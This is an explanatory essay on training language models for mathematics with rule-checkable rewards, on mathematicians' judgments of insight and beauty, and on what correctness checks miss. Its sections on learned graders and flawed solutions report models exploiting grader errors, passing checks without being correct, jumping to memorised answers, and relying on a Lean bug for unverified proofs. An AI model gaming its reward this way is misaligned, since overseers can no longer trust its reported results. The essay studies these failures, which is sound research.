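# Why rule-checkable rewards struggle to capture creativity and insight in mathematical reasoning by language models

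## How is a language model trained on rewards that a fixed rule can check?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Repeatedly drawing tokens from these probabilities produces an answer, a program or a proof. Researchers who study how these models learn call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over every reply it could write to a given problem. If the model is given the same problem eight times, it may write eight different solutions, some right and some wrong.

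A good part of what current models can do in mathematics comes from training that uses the variation among a model's attempts at the same problem. The model attempts a problem many times, a fixed procedure scores each attempt, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. The score is called a rule-checkable reward because a computer can work it out without judgment, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one. Mathematicians value correct results, but they also value insight, elegance and a sense of which questions matter, which the rules in common use don't measure. How much this omission matters depends partly on how the training works.

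### The three stages of training

Training usually starts with next-word prediction. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. Nobody labels the text as true or false. The model picks up notation, standard facts and habits of argument because these help it predict mathematical text. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of these pages, code and other text. It solved 36.2% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In a smaller trial, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 3.0% on MATH without mathematical training and 13.6% after training on the collected pages.

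Developers next fine-tune the model on worked examples. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of problems paired with good solutions, so the model learns to set out its steps in order and finish with an answer. Shao and colleagues used 776,000 such examples, and their model's score on MATH rose to 46.8%. The method is limited because it teaches the model to imitate whatever solutions the developers happened to collect.

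In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own solutions and receives only a score for each, with no example solution to imitate. In the DeepSeekMath project, this stage used about 144,000 questions and raised the MATH score again, to 51.7%. A second neural network, trained to grade solutions, did the grading in that project. Later work kept the learning algorithm but replaced that network with fixed rules. The model just before this stage is called the base model, and it is the natural comparison for measuring what reinforcement learning adds.

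### The two rules

The simpler rule, answer matching, gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model's working does not affect the reward. A program must find the final answer in the model's text, so developers usually ask the model to put the answer in a marked place, such as a box. The program must also treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, and it can use computer algebra software such as SymPy to check that they are equal.

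Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They took an existing method, in which a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, and replaced that model with a checking function. The function gave 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1, a值 they chose after pilot runs and did not tune further. For mathematics they used 7,473 grade-school word problems and 7,500 problems from MATH, and they added a larger set of prompts with checkable instructions about the form of the reply. They acknowledged that earlier work had already trained mathematical skill by answer matching.

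The stricter rule uses a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language exactly when every step follows from the rules. Current work in AI mathematics mostly uses Lean, which is both a formal language and a checker for it. Here is a complete theorem in Lean with its proof:

```
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and states that a + b = b + a for natural numbers a and b. The second line is the proof, which cites Nat.add_comm, the fact in Lean's library that numbers can be added in either order. Lean would reject a proof that instead cited Nat.mul_comm, the corresponding fact about multiplication, because that fact gives a different equation.

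The word "exact" is a tactic, a small command that moves a proof forward, and a serious proof may need hundreds of them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that the tactics build a single data structure encoding the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and a core program called the kernel verifies that structure. Lean's users have also assembled Mathlib, a large shared library of human-written proofs that new proofs can draw on.

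*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) uses Lean to set the reward, which is 1 if the text proves the theorem and 0 if it does not. This rule covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so a lucky guess earns nothing. However, somebody has to state each problem in Lean first, and people have formalised only a tiny fraction of the problems that exist in ordinary language. Answer matching works directly on ordinary language, but it needs problems with a short, known answer, which proof problems do not have.

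### From scores to learning

The training software uses a policy gradient to turn scores into changes in the network. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of a given attempt, then adjusts all the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Training has to compare each attempt's score with the score expected on that problem, because a correct answer to an easy problem is no achievement. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score. Shao and colleagues dropped that network in their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the others. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the second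 network is typically as large as the model being trained, so leaving it out roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The software then raises the probability of the two correct texts and lowers that of the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. Other success counts give other advantages:

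| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on training, and so does a single failure on an easy one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

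If all 8 attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if one solution is far more illuminating than the rest. The same holds if all 8 are wrong. He and colleagues therefore set such groups aside and update the model only on problems with mixed results, which are those it can already solve some of the time.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. In a correct solution, this equally reinforces the decisive idea, the routine algebra around it and any false start the model later abandoned. GRPO also clips each update so that one lucky batch doesn't change the model too much. With a typical setting of 0.2, a correct attempt stops contributing once its probability has risen by about 20%.

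### The penalty for moving away from the base model

A model that chases a reward with no other constraint can lose abilities that the reward does not measure. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(current model, base model),

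where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probability to every text, and it grows as they come apart.

GRPO uses the attempts to estimate the divergence between the current model and the base model. Let u be the base model's probability for an attempt divided by the current model's. The estimate is u − log u − 1. If nothing has changed, u is 1 and the penalty is 0. If training has doubled the probability of the attempt, u is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. Shao and colleagues multiplied the estimate by a β of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the same Chinese company, DeepSeek, used 0.001, which reduces the penalty in this example to about 0.0002, negligible compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek's team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, which allowed the model to move far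 from its starting point over a long run.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the penalty. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β, their models moved further from the starting point, and the models' average score over a broad set of tests usually fell. But the penalty discourages every departure from the base model, including one towards an unusual and better method. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out to help the model explore, and *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also sets β to zero.

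### Why the method spread

DeepSeek-R1 did the most to make the approach popular. Its developers trained a large base model using GRPO and only two rule-checkable rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following a prescribed layout. They skipped fine-tuning on worked examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The solutions were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which is unsurprising because neither reward depended on legibility. For the final R1 model, the team added some fine-tuning and a rule-based reward for keeping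 to one language.

Developers like fixed rules because a short program can use them to mark millions of attempts for almost nothing. Each of the run's 10,400 steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts, more than any panel of mathematicians could mark. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 together at $294,000, excluding the base model.

A neural network can also mark millions of attempts, but DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned graders for mathematics because models tend to find and exploit the graders' errors during long training runs. They saw this happen with a grader for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a learned grader's scores to the rule-checkable reward and got noisier results than with the rule alone. A fixed rule is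 harder to fool, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model may still find outputs that pass the check without being correct.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024, was a landmark in formal proof. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Hubert and colleagues later published the method, which follows the same three stages. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then imitated some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally practised on problems with Lean checking its proofs. To get enough problems, the team had a language model translate about 1 million of them from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were unfaithful, but this did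 little harm, since a mistranslated statement can still be proved or disproved. AlphaProof searched through possible sequences of tactics in the manner of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, instead of using GRPO, and received a small penalty for every tactic it applied.

In 2026 rule-checkable rewards remain standard in published research, and Ba and colleagues describe GRPO as a mainstream method. Less is public about how the largest models are trained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, including mathematics, first by fine-tuning and then by GRPO. It then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of more than ten such experts. The paper attributes the rewards to "reward models tailored to specific success criteria", so it is unclear how much of the mathematical training still relied on fixed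 rules. The makers of the strongest closed models have disclosed much less, so outsiders cannot tell how much of those models' mathematical ability comes from rule-checkable rewards.

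## What do mathematicians mean by insight, elegance and taste, and do they agree?

When mathematicians praise a piece of work, they usually take its correctness for granted. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) looked at the first eleven citations for the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Nine described the winner or the work as "deep", and the other two praised beauty and ingenuity. A developer could in principle train a model to produce such qualities if mathematicians recognise them consistently, but if the words express little more than personal preference, the training would have no clear target.

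### Three qualities in one small theorem

Mathematicians use the same few words of praise for quite different things, which is part of the difficulty. An example from the philosophy of mathematics helps to separate them. A calculator's number pad has 1, 2, 3 in the bottom row, 4, 5, 6 above it and 7, 8, 9 at the top. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in order from either end, then again in reverse, gives a six-digit number. The top row gives 789987, for example, and the left column, read upwards, gives 147741. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37.

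One way to prove this is to carry out the sixteen divisions. The proof is complete, and Lean would accept it. Another proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so that they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

100001a + 10010(a + d) + 1100(a + 2d) = 111111a + 12210d = 1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 33 × 37. After the sixteen divisions the result still looks like a coincidence. The algebra traces it to the even spacing of the digits, and it also covers numbers that no line on the keypad produces, such as 135531. That is insight: an idea that shows why a result holds and that people can carry to other problems.

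Elegance is about how the proof reads. A clumsy writer could spread the same algebra over a page by treating each spacing separately, which would keep the insight but lose the elegance. Taste is about which questions to work on. Most mathematicians would probably not spend an afternoon on calculator numbers, even with a better proof, because the layout of a keypad has little bearing on anything else.

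Scholars of mathematical practice have long distinguished between establishing a result and explaining it. According to a Loughborough University blog post (2024), Gila Hanna, a researcher in mathematics education, separates proofs that confirm from proofs that explain, and argues that purely syntactic methods often give no rationale in terms of the underlying ideas. The topologist William Thurston likewise put human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

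### The classic statements

The best-known writers on mathematical value separated the three qualities less neatly. Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Method* (1908), described discovery as a kind of selection. Anyone can combine known facts in endless new ways, but nearly all the combinations are worthless, and the mathematician's gift is picking out the few that are not. Poincaré thought much of this sifting happened unconsciously, guided by a sense of beauty. Inglis and Aberdein quote his description of that sense as a "real aesthetic feeling that all true mathematicians recognize". In this account the sense of beauty also serves as taste, because mathematicians use it to choose where to look.

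John von Neumann similarly held in his essay "The Mathematician" (1947) that mathematicians choose their subjects and judge their success mainly by aesthetic standards. But he warned that a field that moves far from its empirical origins and follows only aesthetic motives may degenerate into a mass of detail, unless people of exceptional taste guide it.

*Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) draws six criteria from G. H. Hardy's *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940): significance (which Hardy also called seriousness), depth, generality, unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. The first three mostly concern the theorem and the ideas it connects, so they belong with taste. The other three, which Hardy regarded as purely aesthetic, describe the argument. Hardy thought little of proofs that work through a list of cases, which would count against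 the sixteen divisions. He also believed that only people with long technical training could judge these qualities.

Paul Erdős spoke of a Book in which God keeps the best proof of every theorem, and his highest praise for a proof was that it came straight from the Book. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler later published a collection called *Proofs from THE BOOK*, which included many of Erdős's suggestions. They had no definite criteria for choosing the proofs, and Ziegler accepted that different readers might find different proofs perfect.

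In a 1997 essay, Gian-Carlo Rota argued that mathematicians who call a theorem beautiful really mean that it is enlightening. By this he meant that the reader sees how the theorem fits among other results and how it clarifies them. He thought mathematicians avoid saying so because they dislike concepts that come in degrees, as enlightenment does, and he called talk of beauty "a copout". If Rota is right, a reward for insight would also reward beauty, so there would be no need to measure beauty separately.

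Terence Tao's essay "What is good mathematics?" (2007) lists 21 features for which people may value a piece of mathematics, including beauty, elegance, creativity, depth and strength, and does not claim to be complete. A result can do well on some features and badly on others, so the list gives no single ranking. Tao responds by looking at what a result leads to. He uses the history of Szemerédi's theorem, a celebrated result in number theory, to argue that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. A new result has had no time to lead to anything, so Tao relies there on an experienced mathematician's sense that the work is part of a larger puzzle. Inglis and Aberdein are not quite satisfied with this, because students who lack that experience can apparently appreciate the beauty of some arguments too.

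### Does beauty come down to simplicity or understanding?

These claims rest largely on introspection, which is a poor guide to why people judge as they do. Inglis and Aberdein therefore asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. They found four independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

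The correlations with "beautiful" are the most informative part of the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the proofs ranked the same on both adjectives, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| insightful | 0.53 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| simple | 0.08 |

The figure for "simple" is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even "elegant" and "simple" correlated at only 0.15, although the geometer Michael Atiyah had called elegance more or less synonymous with simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so a mathematician who tries to think of a beautiful proof tends to recall a simple one.

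The finding is limited to how people apply the word "simple" to proofs. When Sa and colleagues counted the characters in equations, British mathematicians tended to prefer the shorter ones. Ten extra characters lowered an equation's beauty score by 0.89, on a scale where the best and worst were 3.85 apart. But a short equation is not the same as a simple proof, and counting characters is a crude way to measure the simplicity of either.

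The survey only partly supports Rota. Proofs rated beautiful also tended to be rated enlightening, but "beautiful" correlated more strongly with "elegant" than with "enlightening", and barely at all with "explanatory". The mathematicians also did not treat beauty as all or nothing, since 73% chose one of the three middle options when rating how beautiful their proof was.

Kinnear and Inglis, in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, tested Rota's idea more directly. They gave 146 second-year students Georg Cantor's proof that nobody can list all the numbers between 0 and 1, a standard example of beautiful mathematics. The students rated the proof's aesthetic qualities and their own understanding of it, took a 12-question comprehension test and wrote a short summary for experts to judge. Their aesthetic ratings correlated weakly with their self-rated understanding (0.24)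 and hardly at all with their test scores (0.06) or the quality of their summaries (−0.02). So students who did better on the test or the summary did not tend to admire the proof more. A defender of Rota could reply that he did not have students in the second week of a course in mind, and that a comprehension test may not measure enlightenment. However, six of the questions asked students to apply or transfer the proof's ideas, and scores on those also had only a small correlation with the aesthetic ratings (0.13, not statistically significant).

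### Do mathematicians agree with one another?

Each of the 255 mathematicians in the survey had a different proof in mind, so the survey could not show whether two people would judge the same proof alike. Many mathematicians have assumed that they would. Inglis and Aberdein's *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who believed that mathematical beauty was the same in all countries and at all times.

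The first direct test gave evidence against that belief. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, showed 112 mathematicians one proof from Aigner and Ziegler's collection. The theorem states that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof looks at all lines through at least two of the points, and picks the line and the given point off it that are closest together. If that line contained a third given point, another such pair would be closer still, which is impossible. On the aesthetic scale, 60.4% of the mathematicians scored the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% scored it above, although Aigner and Ziegler had called it "simply the best". Neither career stage nor whether the mathematicians worked in pure or applied mathematics predicted who would like it.

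Sa and colleagues suspected that the rating scale was partly to blame. Two people may agree that one proof is more beautiful than another and still disagree about how much beauty deserves a 4 out of 5. So they showed participants pairs of equations and asked only which was more beautiful. The participants were 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates, who made 20 choices each among 20 equations. The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item i a score s(i) such that

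probability that i beats j = e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + e^s(j)).

To measure agreement, they repeatedly split each group of judges at random, scored the equations separately from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.72 for both groups of mathematicians and 0.70 for the students. British and Chinese mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85, and all three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. In a second experiment, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs. Their agreement was 0.64, and they ranked Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes first.

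This is good evidence for a shared standard, though not a very strict one. The correlations compare group averages, which hide a lot of individual disagreement. The fitted scores for the proofs imply that a mathematician would prefer Euclid's proof to the runner-up only about two times in three. Fame may also have influenced the ratings, since Euler's identity has a reputation for beauty and the researchers did not measure how familiar participants were with each equation. This is a concern because Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgments tend to conform to those of others. In their experiment, pure mathematicians rated a proof more highly when they knew it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*.

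Even people without mathematical training agree to some extent about mathematical beauty. Samuel Johnson, a psychologist, and Stefan Steinerberger, a mathematician, asked 300 laypeople to read four mathematical arguments and rate how similar each was to four landscape paintings, from 0 to 10. One argument was Carl Friedrich Gauss's method for adding up the first n whole numbers, and one painting was a view of Suffolk by John Constable. Their ratings agreed more than chance would produce, and the same happened with clips of classical music. Inglis told Scientific American that he found the results persuasive but counterintuitive, since his own work had led him to expect unstable judgments. Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art* adds that people also tended to agree about how the arguments were beautiful, using nine criteria such as elegance, intricacy and universality.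 However, agreement can be above chance and still be weak, and matching an argument to a painting is different from judging a research proof.

Mathematicians agreed most when researchers asked them about explanation. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, gave 38 mathematicians in New Zealand and the United States nine arguments for the same fact: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. The mathematicians saw two arguments at a time and chose the one that better explained why the fact holds. Agreement between random halves of the group was 0.95. Even in the smaller New Zealand sample, with eight judges in each half, it was 0.88.

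The experiment probably overstates somewhat how much mathematicians agree. The fact being proved is elementary, and the two lowest-scoring arguments, a picture and a computer calculation, hardly count as proofs, so part of the agreement was easy to reach. Insight was also hard to separate from presentation. Two of the arguments used the same factorisation, one in a few lines of prose and the other in a detailed two-column layout. Based on the scores, a mathematician would choose the prose version about 85% of the time, even though participants were told to ignore how a particular audience might receive the argument.

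### How much agreement does a reward need?

The proof checker Lean always returns the same result for the same proof. Judgments of beauty or insight will never be that consistent, but a training signal can tolerate a fair amount of error. The training algorithm GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it needs only relative judgments, the kind people make most consistently. If a single judge picks the better of two proofs two times in three, a majority vote of eleven independent judges picks it about 88% of the time.

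The judge's errors still matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and a judge adds a bonus of 0.01 to the four it rates as more insightful. Those four receive an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if half the attempts had been wrong. So when the attempts are all correct or all wrong, even a tiny bonus has its full effect, including when the judge awards it by mistake.

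Adding judges helps only if their mistakes are independent. If they all favour proofs with a famous name attached, a larger panel will favour them just as much. Averaging also helps little when people want different things. In the study of the single proof from Aigner and Ziegler's collection, the 112 mathematicians fell into three groups: 51 who admired it, 25 who found it useful but not beautiful, and 36 who gave it low marks for everything. A reward based on their average would describe none of the groups well. People also do not fully agree with themselves, which limits how far any judge can agree with another. Sa and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations twice, two to three weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61. The second round used a coarser scale, which may account for some of the inconsistency.

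Sa concludes in a doctoral thesis that mathematicians generally agree in their judgments of beauty but seem to disagree about what makes something beautiful. This gives developers a reason to learn from mathematicians' choices, which doesn't require an agreed definition, rather than write a formula based on, say, Hardy's six criteria.

Insight looks like a more promising target than beauty. Two readers can both see from a proof why the theorem must be true, even if only one of them finds it striking. Inglis and Aberdein argued that the disagreement over the proof from Aigner and Ziegler's collection should extend to other qualities, including how explanatory a proof is, because combinations of their four dimensions could approximate every adjective in the original survey. But the approximation is poor for "explanatory". By the published figures, the survey's factors account for only about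 a third of the variation in how people used that word, and the 112 mathematicians never rated how explanatory the proof was.

It is an open question how far this holds for research mathematics. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point out that if explanation depends on what a reader understands, agreement should fall for more complex or more specialised proofs, which few people are qualified to judge. There is even less evidence about taste, because none of these experiments asked mathematicians which theorems were worth proving. In Tao's account, a theorem's worth depends partly on what later mathematicians make of it, which no panel can know when the proof is new.

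## What does a rule that checks correctness leave out?

Developers who reward only correctness do not have to decide what mathematicians mean by beauty or insight, but some differences between solutions then have no effect on the reward. Answer matching gives full reward to a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. A proof checker catches bad reasoning, but the theorem it checks may not be the one someone meant to prove. Neither rule distinguishes a dull correct proof from an illuminating one. Better checking can reduce errors in reasoning and misstated theorems, but even perfect checking would not reward differences in quality between correct proofs.

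### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a solution like this, with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning, a false positive. It reports false positives across a variety of models, datasets and methods of generating text.

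Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked closely at a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned by answer matching. Four annotators went through its solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition that a step needs | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
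| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct result after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

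One miracle step occurred when the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, stated the correct pair without deriving it, and checked that pair only for n = 1. To find the source of such answers, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without showing any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers think the model probably memorized some answers during its first stage of training. If so, answer matching rewards it for jumping to a memorized answer when its derivation fails.

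Checking only final answers can greatly inflate a model's measured ability. With 1,024 attempts at each problem of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the small model found a sound solution to only 26.7% of them, but its score was 31.2 points higher when only right answers were counted. Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 questions for which all of the small model's right answers had come with flawed solutions. Flawed solutions made up 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These questions were deliberately hard cases, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, and all four models are now old. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) also found, using 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, that final answers alone grossly overestimated how well the models of the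 time could reason.

Training by answer matching can make a model's reasoning contradict its answers more often. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a model trained this way on problems with images improved from 51% to 54% correct. Over the later part of the run, the share of its solutions whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 6% to 19%.

However, a rule that accepts some wrong answers does not always do much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training models to write programs with a standard set of tests, which lets some wrong programs pass, and with a stricter set. After 400 steps, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) helps explain why results vary. When a rule rewards a faulty habit, the harm depends mainly on how often the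 model shows the habit before training and how well the habit fits with correct answers. Jumping to a remembered answer is worrying because the base model can already do it on many problems before training.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker rejects unjustified steps, but it certifies only the formal statement it is given, which may not match the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum on that set. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true because comparing a point with itself satisfies it. A model that proved the trivial version would earn the same reward as one that proved the theorem.

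Lean's conventions can also lead to mistakes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, and 2/0 also equals 0. Their programs found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions, in 13 versions of five widely used problem collections. The versions overlap, so this count is not an error rate. Other mistakes were simple slips, such as a formal version of an Erdős problem that required m to be nonzero instead of n. The checking software has also had bugs. Until a fix in Lean 4.20, one tactic could report success on a theorem that the kernel had never verified, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

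In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their own system used GPT-5.2 with search tools and Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers examined all the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 23.8% of the 227 statements. One faulty translation was the claim that any non-empty collection of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the collection containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions but lacks the identity.

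The error messages raised the share of translations that Lean accepted by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that failed the test of meaning. The system had often repaired the code by changing the meaning of the statement.

Newer models do far better. The same study found errors in 0.5% of the well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and 1.4% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

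Research problems remain harder to state correctly. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that includes 1,642 open conjectures, has corrected 291 misstatements. Automated provers run regularly on the collection, and their apparent successes mostly reveal further misstatements. The difficulty also arises in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary language to run an AI research system on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Experts could grade 200 of the solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 solved a different reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

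Misstated theorems probably undermine claims about what a model has proved more than they harm its training, since AlphaProof learned well from millions of imperfect translations. Errors can also lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from the problem collections. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one then solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two.

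### Two correct proofs, one reward

Now suppose that all the reasoning is sound and all the theorems are stated correctly. Sixty-four players enter a knockout tournament. How many matches does it take to find the winner? One solution adds up the rounds: 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. Another uses the fact that each match eliminates exactly one player, so eliminating everyone but the winner takes 63 matches.

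Both solutions are complete, but only the elimination argument explains the answer. With 100 players, some have to sit out a round, and the sum becomes 50 + 25 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 99. The total is again one less than the number of players, but the addition doesn't show why. The elimination argument covers every number of players. Similar reasoning shows that breaking a chocolate bar into 64 squares takes 63 breaks, because each break adds one piece.

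Answer matching gives both solutions a reward of 1, and so would a proof checker if the model wrote them out in Lean. To see what training then does to them, recall that it maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of producing a text y, q(y) for the trained model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is

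Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

where the sums run over all texts and the probabilities q(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one text to another brings no gain. This means that R(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) has the same value for every text. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula for any reward, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) states it for rewards of 0 and 1. If A and B are both correct, exp(R/β) and Z are the same for both and cancel:

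q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B).

So the best possible policy keeps correct proofs in exactly the proportions they had in the base model. Suppose the base model adds up the rounds 30% of the time, uses elimination 2% of the time and is otherwise wrong, and choose β so that exp(1/β) is 100:

| Solution | Base probability | Probability × exp(R/β) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rounds | 0.30 | 30 | 0.918 |
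| Elimination | 0.02 | 2 | 0.061 |
| Wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.021 |

The success rate has risen from 32% to about 98%, and each correct solution is about three times as likely as before, so adding the rounds is still 15 times as likely as elimination. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this ratio. With the β of 0.04 used for DeepSeekMath, the wrong solutions practically disappear and the correct ones split 93.75% to 6.25%, which is again 15 to 1. Giving 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1 doesn't change the ratio either.

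Without any penalty, the reward does not determine the proportions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the objective then depends only on the total probability of all correct outputs. A model that always adds the rounds is as good by this measure as one that always uses elimination. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that keeping the base model's proportions is one of countless optimal solutions, and where a model ends up depends on chance and the details of the algorithm. Real training runs also stop before reaching an optimum, and in experiments the model often loses variety along the way.

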